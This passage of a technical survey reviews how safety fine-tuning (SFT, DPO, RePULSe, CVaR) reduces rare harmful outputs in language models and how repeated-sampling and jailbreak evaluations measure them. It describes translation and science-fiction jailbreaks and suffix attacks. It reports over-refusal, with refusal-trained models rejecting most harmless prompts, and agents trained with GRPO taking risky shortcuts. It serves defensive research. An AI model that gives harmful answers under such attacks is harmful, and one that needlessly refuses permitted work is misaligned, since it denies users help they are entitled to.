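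SFT did better than DPO in a small experiment on OPT-350M. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, tested 50 prompts containing the words "kill", "murder" or "rape" and used a reward model to label the answers. The untrained model gave 21 harmless answers, SFT 24, DPO 18, and SFT followed by DPO 22. Pant writes in the abstract that the combination was best on every measure, but SFT alone gave more harmless answers.

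A spread of six answers out of 50 could easily be due to chance. The training was also unequal, because SFT updated the whole model for two passes through the data, while DPO trained a small set of added weights for one pass. Both methods were weak here, since even the best model gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts.

#### Opposite effects in Arabic

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) used the largest test set here, with 1,254 harmful prompts and 10,823 harmless ones. It applied DPO to models already trained with SFT on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals. The table shows refusal rates for the four models compared directly.

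| Model | Harmful prompts refused after SFT | After DPO | Harmless prompts refused after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% | 88.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 89.5% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% | 96.2% | 22.0% | 31.3% |

DPO made three models refuse less and one, Llama, refuse more. In the pairs for harmful prompts, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was a harmful answer, unlike the pairs of similar refusals that caused problems in Razin and colleagues' experiment. But in the pairs for harmless prompts, the preferred response was a helpful answer and the rejected one was a refusal. Half of the data therefore penalised refusals, which could explain why three models refused less, but not why Llama refused more.

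These are refusal rates, and an answer that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful. When annotators examined 44 such answers to harmful prompts, they judged 25 harmful, 9 refusals that leaked some harmful content, 6 confused or irrelevant, and 4 safe redirections. In the same audit, the automatic judge agreed with the human labels on only 88.7% of answers. It estimated the refusal rate on harmful prompts at 82.0%, compared with 76.7% based on the human labels. This 5.3-point difference is about as large as the changes that DPO caused.

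Zbib and colleagues also trained each model on refusals alone. Refusal of harmful prompts neared its maximum within a few steps, but three models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by step 10, and the other two by step 30. Positive-only training can therefore reduce measured harm to very low levels if a useless model is acceptable. A fair comparison between losses would have to hold the refusal rate on harmless prompts constant, which most of these studies don't do.

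#### Three failed attempts in Portuguese

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese from complying with harmful requests. Two attempts were on an earlier version of the model and one was on the released version.

The second attempt is the most informative because its training statistics looked excellent, yet the trained model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. Each training pair set a refusal against a harmful answer that the model itself had written. By the end of training, the model favoured the refusal in nearly every pair, with an average reward margin of 1.03.

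DPO's implicit reward, here with $\beta = 0.1$, explains how both can be true. If the logged values follow its usual definition, the reward of 0.85 for the refusals means that their log-probability rose by 8.5, making them about 5,000 times more likely. The harmful answers became only about six times less likely. If a particular refusal had started at one in a trillion, it would have reached five in a billion, still too rare to see in a sample. Menezes and colleagues likewise conclude that the margin compares two given texts and doesn't show which token the model will generate first when it writes freely.

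After SFT on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful and general examples, the released model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts, compared with roughly 1–3% before this stage. A manual check of the six responses not counted as refusals found only one real failure.

This result is evidence against the view that penalties matter most when the starting model seldom gives good answers. The Portuguese model almost never refused, yet SFT succeeded and DPO with the model's own harmful answers failed. The evidence is not conclusive, because the second DPO attempt had only 153 training steps at a low learning rate and used the earlier version of the model. The third attempt used the newer version and about 28,400 pairs from other sources, but Menezes and colleagues give no refusal count for it.

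#### A perfect score in Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Hausa, a West African language. On 500 harmful prompts, every version, including the model before any Hausa training, scored 100% for refusal. The judge had only two labels, safe and unsafe, and the original model's Hausa was too poor to give usable harmful instructions. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, it produced a garbled description of the shop, which the judge counted as a refusal.

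The visible effect of DPO was on harmless prompts. The model refused 40.5% of these prompts after SFT on the 3,000 human-corrected examples and 24.5% after SFT on the full 10,000. DPO lowered both figures to 11.0%. It also made the language much worse, with 94% to 95% of the answers to harmful prompts rated low in quality.

Lemofouet and colleagues interpret this as DPO teaching the model when to refuse but not how. Another possibility is that DPO undid the SFT, since the DPO models score close to the untuned model on nearly every measure and some of their answers are almost identical to its answers. An implementation error, such as running the DPO weights without the SFT weights beneath them, would also produce this pattern.

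### What one answer per prompt can detect

Solving the earlier formula for the chance of at least one harmful answer gives the smallest rate that a study with $n$ independent answers would detect 95% of the time:

$$r_{\min} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies this to the safety comparisons, assuming a perfect judge. Each study took one answer per prompt from each trained model.

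| Study | Harmful prompts | Smallest rate detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zbib and colleagues | 1,254 | 0.24% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 520 | 0.57% |
| Lu and colleagues | 518 | 0.58% |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | 500 | 0.60% |
| Menezes and colleagues, SFT | 218 | 1.4% |
| Pant | 50 | 5.8% |
| Menezes and colleagues, second DPO attempt | 16 | 17% |

Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds. Pooling the 1,560 answers lowers the limit to 0.19%, but that limit applies to the average of the three trained models, not to any one of them. Mistral gave one harmful answer in 1,560 (0.06%) after DPO, and the version trained on more natural refusals gave three (0.19%). That difference is too small to rank the two methods.

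Adolphs and colleagues give no prompt count for their toxicity test, so their results are not in the table. A score that rounds to 99.9% needs at least 667 replies, so their limit was probably no higher than about 0.45%.

Two models might have average risks of one in 10,000 and one in ten million of answering a harmful prompt harmfully. On 520 prompts with one sampled answer each, the first has a 95% chance of giving no harmful answers and the second a 99.995% chance, so they would usually tie. If each model received a million harmful prompts a day, the first would give about 100 harmful answers daily and the second about one every ten days.

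Greedy decoding makes the problem worse because it removes the randomness that the residual probability describes. Pant turned off random sampling and stopped each answer at 50 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding with a limit of 100 tokens for the Llama answers they gave to additional judges. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search, which kept the ten most likely partial replies and returned one finished reply. Lemofouet and colleagues don't report their decoding settings.

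Under greedy decoding, a model that opens with a refusal in 90% of samples and a harmful answer in 10% scores the same as one that opens with a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, because both refuse. Their risks under ordinary sampling differ a thousandfold. With greedy decoding, the detection limits above apply only to the share of prompts on which the model's greedy answer is harmful. They don't cover its other answers, however many prompts are tested. Short length limits can also hide harm that begins later in an answer.

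Measuring the risk on each prompt more precisely could reverse a ranking. For example, one model might always fail on 1% of harmful prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 0.1% risk of failing on every prompt. The first model would score worse on average in these tests. But a user who repeated an ordinary harmful request 3,000 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful completion from the second model, and no chance of getting one from the first on 99% of prompts.

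None of these studies sampled repeatedly from the same model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI would suit such a test because the institute published the weights after each stage. The test would use the same prompts, sampling settings and judge at every stage and draw thousands of answers to each prompt.

The experiment would also need a control, because each later stage adds data and training steps as well as a new loss. A drop in harm after DPO might come from the extra good examples alone. Continuing SFT on only the chosen answers, for the same number of steps, would separate the effect of the new loss from that of the extra data and training. With these four versions, 100 prompts and 30,000 draws per prompt, the experiment would take 12 million completions and could detect a risk of one in 10,000 on each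 prompt. Detecting a risk of one in ten million by the same method would take 12 billion completions.

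## Can training be aimed at the rarest harmful outputs?

Training can be aimed at the rarest harmful outputs, but only if those outputs can be found. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers slows down as harmful outputs become rarer, much as SFT does, because the model seldom produces the outputs that most need a penalty. The most direct remedy is to train a second model to produce bad outputs and then penalise the first model for them, which has worked in small models. Other methods give more weight to the worst answers or the hardest prompts, but mostly affect failures that are already fairly common.

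### Why reinforcement learning slows down

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that reinforcement learning directly lowers a bad answer's probability only when the model samples that answer. Otherwise the probability falls only through normalisation or through penalties on similar answers.

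Suppose that in the two-outcome model a refusal earns a reward of 1 and the harmful answer 0. Drawing the harmful answer triggers almost the full push of gradient ascent, but this happens in only a share $h$ of draws. On average, the logit gap $m$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2h(1-h)$$

This rate is the SFT rate multiplied by $1-h$. Late in training that factor is close to 1, so $h \approx 1/(2t)$, as with SFT. Starting from even odds, $h$ reaches one in 1,000 at $t = 506$, compared with 502 for SFT. A harsher penalty changes only the constant in this approximation. If the rewards differ by 100 instead of 1, $h$ falls as $1/(200t)$.

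Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, for softmax models with one free logit per action, the shortfall from the best possible reward after $t$ training steps shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and no faster. This holds even with the exact gradient, which averages over every possible answer. They also showed that adding a bonus for varied answers makes convergence exponential, but the model then converges to a distribution that still includes the bad answer. With a reward gap of 1 between the good and bad answers and a bonus weight of 0.1, the bad answer would keep a probability of about one in 22,000.

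Real training uses only a sample of the model's possible answers. In Zhao and colleagues' smaller language-model experiment, the standard methods used about 400,000 sampled answers. A bad output with a probability of one in a million on every prompt would have a 67% chance of never appearing during that training.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one by its reward's distance from the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* that a group of uniformly good answers gives no learning signal, because every distance is zero. If one answer in 16 fails, its score is about −3.9, a much stronger penalty than the raw difference. But when $h$ is small, only a small fraction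 of groups, about $16h$, contain a failure. In the two-outcome model, $h$ then falls as roughly $1/(7.7t)$, about four times faster than before but still proportional to $1/t$.

### Giving the worst answers more weight

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of a model's answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J 6B to raise CVaR instead of the overall average reward. In the two-outcome model, once $h$ is below $\alpha$, the CVaR is $1 - h/\alpha$. Its gradient is $1/\alpha$ times that of the average reward, so $h$ falls as $\alpha/(2t)$. Training on the worst 10% of answers therefore reduces $h$ ten times faster in this range, but $h$ still falls only in proportion to $1/t$.

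*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares different values of $\alpha$ on Pythia-70M. On a safety dataset where higher scores mean less harm, a model trained on its worst 10% of answers averaged 8.48 over its worst 20%, while a model trained on its worst 90% averaged 5.57. Over the worst 80%, their averages were much closer, at 9.14 and 8.74 respectively. The paper's method trains a single model whose risk level the user can set at run time, and this model nearly matched models trained separately for each level.

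The smallest $\alpha$ in those training runs was 0.1, which selects the worst tenth of outputs. If harmful answers have a probability of one in 10,000, they make up only one in 1,000 of that tenth. Setting $\alpha$ to one in 10,000 would isolate them, but training would then discard 9,999 of every 10,000 samples. Zhao and colleagues describe this waste of samples as a central difficulty with CVaR.

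In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) weight the worst attempts more heavily, without a fixed cut-off. They trained agents that run code and change files, so one bad action can do lasting damage. Acting directly usually succeeds, so the average reward favours risky shortcuts. All three of their open models were less safe after GRPO than before training, and safer after TAP than before training. Like CVaR, the weighting can act only on failures among the sampled attempts.

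### Training a second model to find bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, changes where the samples come from. It defines a target distribution that favours answers with low rewards:

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{-\gamma\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $p$ is the model in training, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million and a reward 7 points below that of the usual refusal. With $\gamma = 2$, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, so its probability under the target distribution is 55%.

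Nobody can sample from this target directly, because that would require scoring every possible answer. RePULSe therefore trains a second language model, the proposal, to imitate the target. The training objective penalises the proposal for missing any part of the target, so that it finds many kinds of bad answer. Importance weights correct for the remaining mismatch between the proposal and the target.

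Each update to the main model then moves its weights along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\bigl[(r - b)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\bigr] - w\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\bigl[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with the average reward as the baseline $b$. The second is gradient ascent on the bad answers, with weight $w$. Zhao and colleagues chose gradient ascent over unlikelihood because unlikelihood pushes only weakly on rare tokens. A large $w$ damaged average performance, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best.

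In the two-outcome model with a perfect proposal, the second term makes the logit gap grow at about $2w$ times the harmful answer's share of the target. While that share is large, the harmful probability falls exponentially. Once the answer is too rare for the tilt to compensate, at around one in a million with the example's tilt, its share shrinks and the probability falls as $1/t$ again. Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with much stronger tilts, with $\gamma$ between 5 and 30.

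The target also changes with the model. If a penalty moves probability from one harmful wording to another, the second wording becomes more likely under the target, and the proposal can learn to produce it. This could counter the displacement problem, although the experiments did not test it separately. In limited tests, targets based on the original model worked less well.

An earlier version applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the bad answers, using their average reward as the baseline. It failed badly because it reinforced answers that were slightly better than the other bad ones, and the main model soon learned to produce them.

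#### The two-token experiment

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe in a setting where they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output was bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. The total probability is the probability that the first token is listed, plus the probability that an unlisted first token is followed by a listed one, summed over the roughly 50,000 unlisted tokens.

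Standard reinforcement learning quickly lowered the total probability of bad outputs at first, then made little progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended far lower, with nearly the same average reward. The plateau under standard reinforcement learning fits the sampling argument, because each batch had 500 samples, and once the total is well below one in 500, most batches contain no bad output.

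The models could earn equal rewards without still writing well. Training had no penalty for drifting from the original model, and typical outputs near the end included "member member" and "contributor contributor". The experiment shows that RePULSe can keep reducing a known tail, but provides little evidence of how it affects useful text.

#### Tests on 135 million and 1 billion parameters

The larger experiments used a mix of adversarial and ordinary prompts. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if the reward model scored it below a threshold, which they chose by reading examples.

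| Setting | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Score that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Held-out test prompts | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Samples per test prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe samples from two models, and Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. The main model therefore got half as many updates under RePULSe as under the other methods. RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the share of bad outputs, though with the 135M model the advantage appeared only at the lower bad-output rates. A version that drew its bad answers from the main model instead of a trained proposal did worse, which suggests that training the proposal helps.

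These tests can detect rarer bad outputs than the comparisons of SFT and DPO could. With 50,000 test samples from each trained 135M model, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad output if the true rate is 0.006%. Zhao and colleagues also compared the methods on the worst 0.01% of answers, with similar results, but that is only five answers per run. A rate of one in a million is still far too low for these tests to detect reliably.

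RePULSe was also tested against an automated attack that searches for a ten-token string to add to a prompt. An attack succeeded if at least one of 1,000 samples fell below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, but the test covered only ten prompts.

On ordinary prompts, the proposal's low-reward answers tended to be nonsense rather than harmful, so some of the training effort went into suppressing bad writing. The same reward model guided training and defined the bad outputs in the test. Measuring how much of the improvement was in safety would require a separate harm judge.

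#### What limits RePULSe

RePULSe's advantage probably depends on training until the main model has nearly stopped improving. To reach that point with limited computing power, Zhao and colleagues used fairly strong KL penalties, which keep the model close to its original version. With weaker penalties, two passes of RePULSe fell far short of four passes of standard training. They expect RePULSe to eventually outperform standard training with weaker penalties too, but haven't shown it.

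A KL penalty also leaves some harm in place by design. For the 1B model, the penalty's weight $\beta$ was 2. If a bad answer scores 10 points below a good one, the formula behind DPO implies that perfect training cuts the bad answer's odds relative to the good one by a factor of only $e^5$, or about 150. Reducing those odds further would lower the penalised reward.

The bigger question is whether the method would work on a model that is already safe. The proposal can start as a copy of the main model, so at first it almost never produces serious harm either. It has to learn from small differences in reward between mostly harmless answers. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be harder with a better-trained starting model. If the training succeeds, the developer also has a capable model trained to be harmful, which could be stolen or leaked.

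### Restarting from a failed answer

Kim and colleagues made rare failures common in training without using a second model. They worked with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had come to answer many of its mathematics training questions correctly almost every time. They sampled 128 answers to each question and, if any were wrong, cut one off at the point from which the model recovered about half the time. They then started reinforcement learning from that partial answer.

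Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same questions. The improved model was better at recovering from a bad start, but it also departed more often from a good one.

A safety version could start from the opening of a rare harmful answer and reward the model for abandoning it. That would train the later positions in a response that training on ordinary refusals barely affects. It would need at least one failure to start from, and the model had none in 128 attempts on 2,455 of the 7,500 mathematics questions. The opening itself would also remain as likely as before, unless the training carried over to it.

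### Safe answers to the hardest prompts

Developers often feed failures back into training, either as bad examples or as prompts for new safe answers. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both approaches. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) uses only positive examples.

Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks and drew 64 answers to each from the model they wanted to improve. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept only the prompts that had produced both harmful and safe answers, which left 2,388 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers and ran SFT on the half of the pool with the highest rates of harmful answers.

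This suits SFT, because its gradient is largest on prompts that often produce harmful outputs. In the two-outcome model, a prompt that produces a harmful output half the time gets a gradient 32 times as large as one that does so once in 64 attempts.

The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and refusal rates on two kinds of harmless prompt. One kind, the look-alikes, is written like a jailbreak but contains no harmful request. In the mixed versions, half of the training examples were look-alikes with helpful answers.

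| Model | Training | Attack success | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B | Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B | Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| 8B | Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 8B | Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B | None | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B | Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
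| 3B | Random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| 3B | Hardest half, mixed | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B | Random half, mixed | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Without the harmless examples in training, attack success fell to about 1–3%, but the models also refused most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. On two sets of such prompts, refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Mixing in the harmless examples reduced these refusals to 30–51% for the 8B model and 52–72% for the 3B model, while attack success rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

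The mixed versions are more helpful in every row and safer in none, so the choice depends on how much a developer values helpfulness and safety, although Gupta and colleagues call these versions strictly better trade-offs. On a second set of attacks, WildGuardMix, the attacks succeeded against the mixed 8B models 2.9% and 4.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% before training. In the mixed versions, choosing the hardest prompts instead of a random half lowered WildJailbreak attack success by about 3 points but also led to more refusals of look-alikes.

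Some of the 3B model's improvement may not come from the hard prompts. Training it on its own answers to ordinary harmless prompts cut its harmful rate on WildJailbreak from 20.1% to 11.8%, but raised its harmful rate on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, from 8.0% to 10.6%.

The method targets rare prompts more than rare outputs. The hardest half contained only prompts that failed at least about 9% of the time on the 8B model and 12% on the 3B model. A prompt with a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer on each draw has only a 6% chance of producing one in 64 draws and entering the pool. Gupta and colleagues also tested with greedy decoding, so their results don't show what happened to the less likely answers.

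### Limiting how many prompts get worse

A developer may also want to preserve a model's existing safety while training it for something else. Many methods limit the average damage on a set of safety examples, but a few large failures can barely change the average. If 1% of the safe answers each lose 10 nats of log-probability and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is only 0.1 nats.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, instead limit the share of examples that get noticeably worse. Let $\Delta_i$ be the fall in the log-probability of safe answer $i$ since training began. With $n$ safety examples, the constraint is

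$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so at most 5% of the safe answers may lose more than 0.1 nats. If an ordinary training step satisfies the constraint, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that keeps the model within the limit.

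Gradient descent can't use a count directly, because a count changes in jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the indicator with a ramp that is never smaller than it, $\max(1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1),\, 0)$, which simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i,\, 0)$. The constraint therefore limits the average increase in loss to 0.005 nats, with improvements counted as zero. This guarantees the 5% limit on the examples measured, but it is still a limit on an average. It differs from the usual average limit mainly in that gains on some examples can't offset losses on others.

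In the experiments, half of the 1,000 training examples for each task were harmful answers, added to imitate an attack. The table gives results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with harm measured on 700 held-out prompts.

| Model | Harmful before task training | After plain SFT | After constrained training | Maths accuracy, plain SFT | Maths accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
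| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept harm close to its starting level on all three models, but the 4B model reached less than half the accuracy that plain SFT achieved. On SST-2, which involves labelling film reviews as positive or negative, the constraint lowered accuracy by at most a few points. As the share of poisoned examples in that task rose from 5% to 50%, the 4B model's harmful rate stayed between 31% and 34% with the constraint, but rose from 43% to 55% with plain SFT. The constraint makes each training step take about twice as long.

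Preserving a model's safety helps only if the model was safe to begin with, and these models gave harmful answers to 35% to 79% of the test prompts before the attack. The constraint would also allow a large relative increase in rare harm. If the harmful probability on every safety prompt rose from one in a million to 0.4%, taken proportionally from all other answers, the log-probability of each safe answer would fall by only about 0.004 nats, which is within the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest applying a future version to the model's own answers, scored by a reward model. That would measure harm more directly but would still depend on sampling the rare answers.

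## How much harmful probability remains in released models?

In small released models, enough harmful probability remains that many harmful requests succeed if someone repeats them enough times. Researchers drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five such models. Depending on the model, a harm judge flagged at least one answer to between 18% and 99.5% of the requests. Under greedy decoding, four of the five models gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the requests.

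These figures come from naive sampling, which means drawing completions and counting the harmful ones. The method works on any model and doesn't require access to the weights. But when harmful completions are rare, it requires a very large number of samples, and the completions that the judge wrongly flags as harmful can outnumber the real cases.

### What a count can establish

If $k$ of $n$ independent completions of one prompt are harmful, the natural estimate of the query risk $Q$ is $k/n$, and its precision depends mostly on $k$.

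If $k = 0$, the estimate is zero, but the true risk may not be. By the $3/n$ rule given earlier, 10,000 clean completions put an upper limit of about 0.03% on the risk for a single prompt, with 95% confidence. With 313 prompts, a few may produce only clean completions by chance despite a higher risk, so the limit that covers all of them at once with the same confidence is about 0.09%.

If ten of 10,000 completions are harmful, the standard 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) for the true probability runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If the true probability were at the lower end, ten or more harmful completions would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, ten or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Angell and colleagues use the same example in a footnote but misprint the upper end as 0.00018. If only one of 10,000 completions is harmful, the interval is relatively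 much wider, running from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a range of more than 200-fold.

The standard error, relative to the risk itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-Q}{nQ}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nQ}}$$

Here $nQ$ is the expected number of harmful completions, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 of them. For a single prompt, that takes 10,000 draws if the risk is one in 100 and 100 million if it is one in a million. At the lower risk, a set of 313 prompts would take 31 billion draws.

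### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues took their 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and used no jailbreaks. The requests range widely in severity, from poisoning a neighbour's dog to posting fake reviews of a rival bar. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1 from each of five instruction-tuned models, almost 16 million answers in total, and compared them with a single greedy answer per request. They told their judge that a legal or ethical disclaimer does not make an answer a refusal if the answer still contains useful information.

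| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | Lowest average risk that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

For Olmo-3-7B, 0.3% is one request out of 313, and 17.9% is 56. Testing this model only with greedy decoding would have made it look almost perfectly safe.

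The last column is calculated from the one before it. If every request carried the same risk $Q$, the expected share with at least one harmful answer would be $1-(1-Q)^{10{,}000}$, and solving for $Q$ gives the value in the table. When risks differ between requests, the average must be higher to produce the same share, so this value is a floor. The true averages could be much higher. If Llama-3.1-8B answered five of the 313 requests harmfully half the time, those five alone would bring its average to 0.8%, about 60 times the floor.

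Most of the requests that eventually drew a harmful answer needed many attempts. When each request in a subset of 100 was sampled 100 times, 11% drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, 17% from Qwen2.5-7B and 5% from Phi-4. Angell and colleagues note that safety evaluations with repeated sampling typically draw hundreds of answers per input. Even 300 harmless answers in a row are consistent with a 1% chance of harm per answer.

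#### A ranking that reversed

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to the same number of requests under greedy decoding. With few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but beyond about 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

Such a reversal can happen when one model's risk falls on fewer requests, as in the earlier example. Suppose model A has a 1% risk on 20% of requests and none on the rest, while model B has a risk of one in 2,000 on 40% of them. The expected results are:

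| Draws per request | Model A: requests with a harmful answer | Model B: requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 15.7% |
| 10,000 | 20.0% | 39.7% |

Model B looks twice as bad as model A after 10,000 draws, but its average risk is a tenth of model A's. The 10,000-draw result matters for a user who keeps repeating one request, while the average matters for ordinary traffic. Such a study is therefore most useful when it also reports the number of harmful answers to each request.

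#### Why the counts do not isolate one kind of training

All five models went through preference training after supervised fine-tuning, and some also had reinforcement learning. The counts therefore reflect the combined effect of positive and negative training. They cannot show how much harmful probability would remain after positive-only fine-tuning, or whether the later stages raised or lowered that amount.

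The models also differ in size, pretraining data and safety examples. Olmo-3-7B did much better than Qwen2.5-7B at about the same size, but either the pretraining data or the safety examples could be the reason. The comparison within each row also changes two things at once, because the greedy answer differs from the 10,000 samples in both temperature and number.

Angell and colleagues also used these counts to check a cheaper estimator.

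### Fifty requests and three judges

A smaller test shows how much such results depend on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, 100 times each in the same wording. They sampled at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. They ran three automatic judges on the answers, and one author inspected the answers by hand.

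| Judge | What counts as harmful | Requests harmful with one answer | Requests harmful with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | No phrase from a list of refusals | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Risk score above 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions | Not a refusal, and specific and convincing enough | 0% | 50% |
| Manual inspection | The author's own judgement | Not reported | About 42% |

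The model got a perfect score from all three automatic judges on single answers, but the judges' scores differed widely when there were 100 answers to each request. Keyword matching gave the highest figure because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Some answers were useless, incoherent text containing words from the request.

The Qwen3 judge applies a stricter test. It gives a refusal a score of zero. Otherwise it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is

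$$\frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness} - 2}{8}$$

An answer counts as harmful if its score is above 0.5. Two middling ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, so the answer just misses.

The manual figure is the most believable of the four but the least formal. Nguyen and colleagues call it an informal observation based on subjective judgement, though it agreed closely with the Qwen3 judge on the answers that judge had flagged. They leave open whether the extra successes are harmful behaviour that training had only made less likely, or whether repeated sampling mainly produces odd text that the judges wrongly count as harmful. If the manual figure is roughly right, odd text can't explain all of the extra successes.

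With a success rate of 42% over 100 attempts, the average chance that an answer is harmful could be as low as 0.54%. At that rate, a test of 50 requests with one answer each would find no harmful answers 76% of the time, so it is unsurprising that the single-answer test found none. The harmful answers appeared even though the sampling settings discarded unlikely tokens (top-k 40, top-p 0.9).

A stricter judge does not solve the problem, because judges also use different criteria for success. In the same study, a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the resulting answers from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. But for a jailbreak that puts requests inside a science-fiction story, the success rate was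 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge.

### When false alarms outnumber real harm

More samples give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. With 50 answers to each request, it would mark 39.5% of requests as successful attacks even if every answer were harmless, assuming its mistakes are independent.

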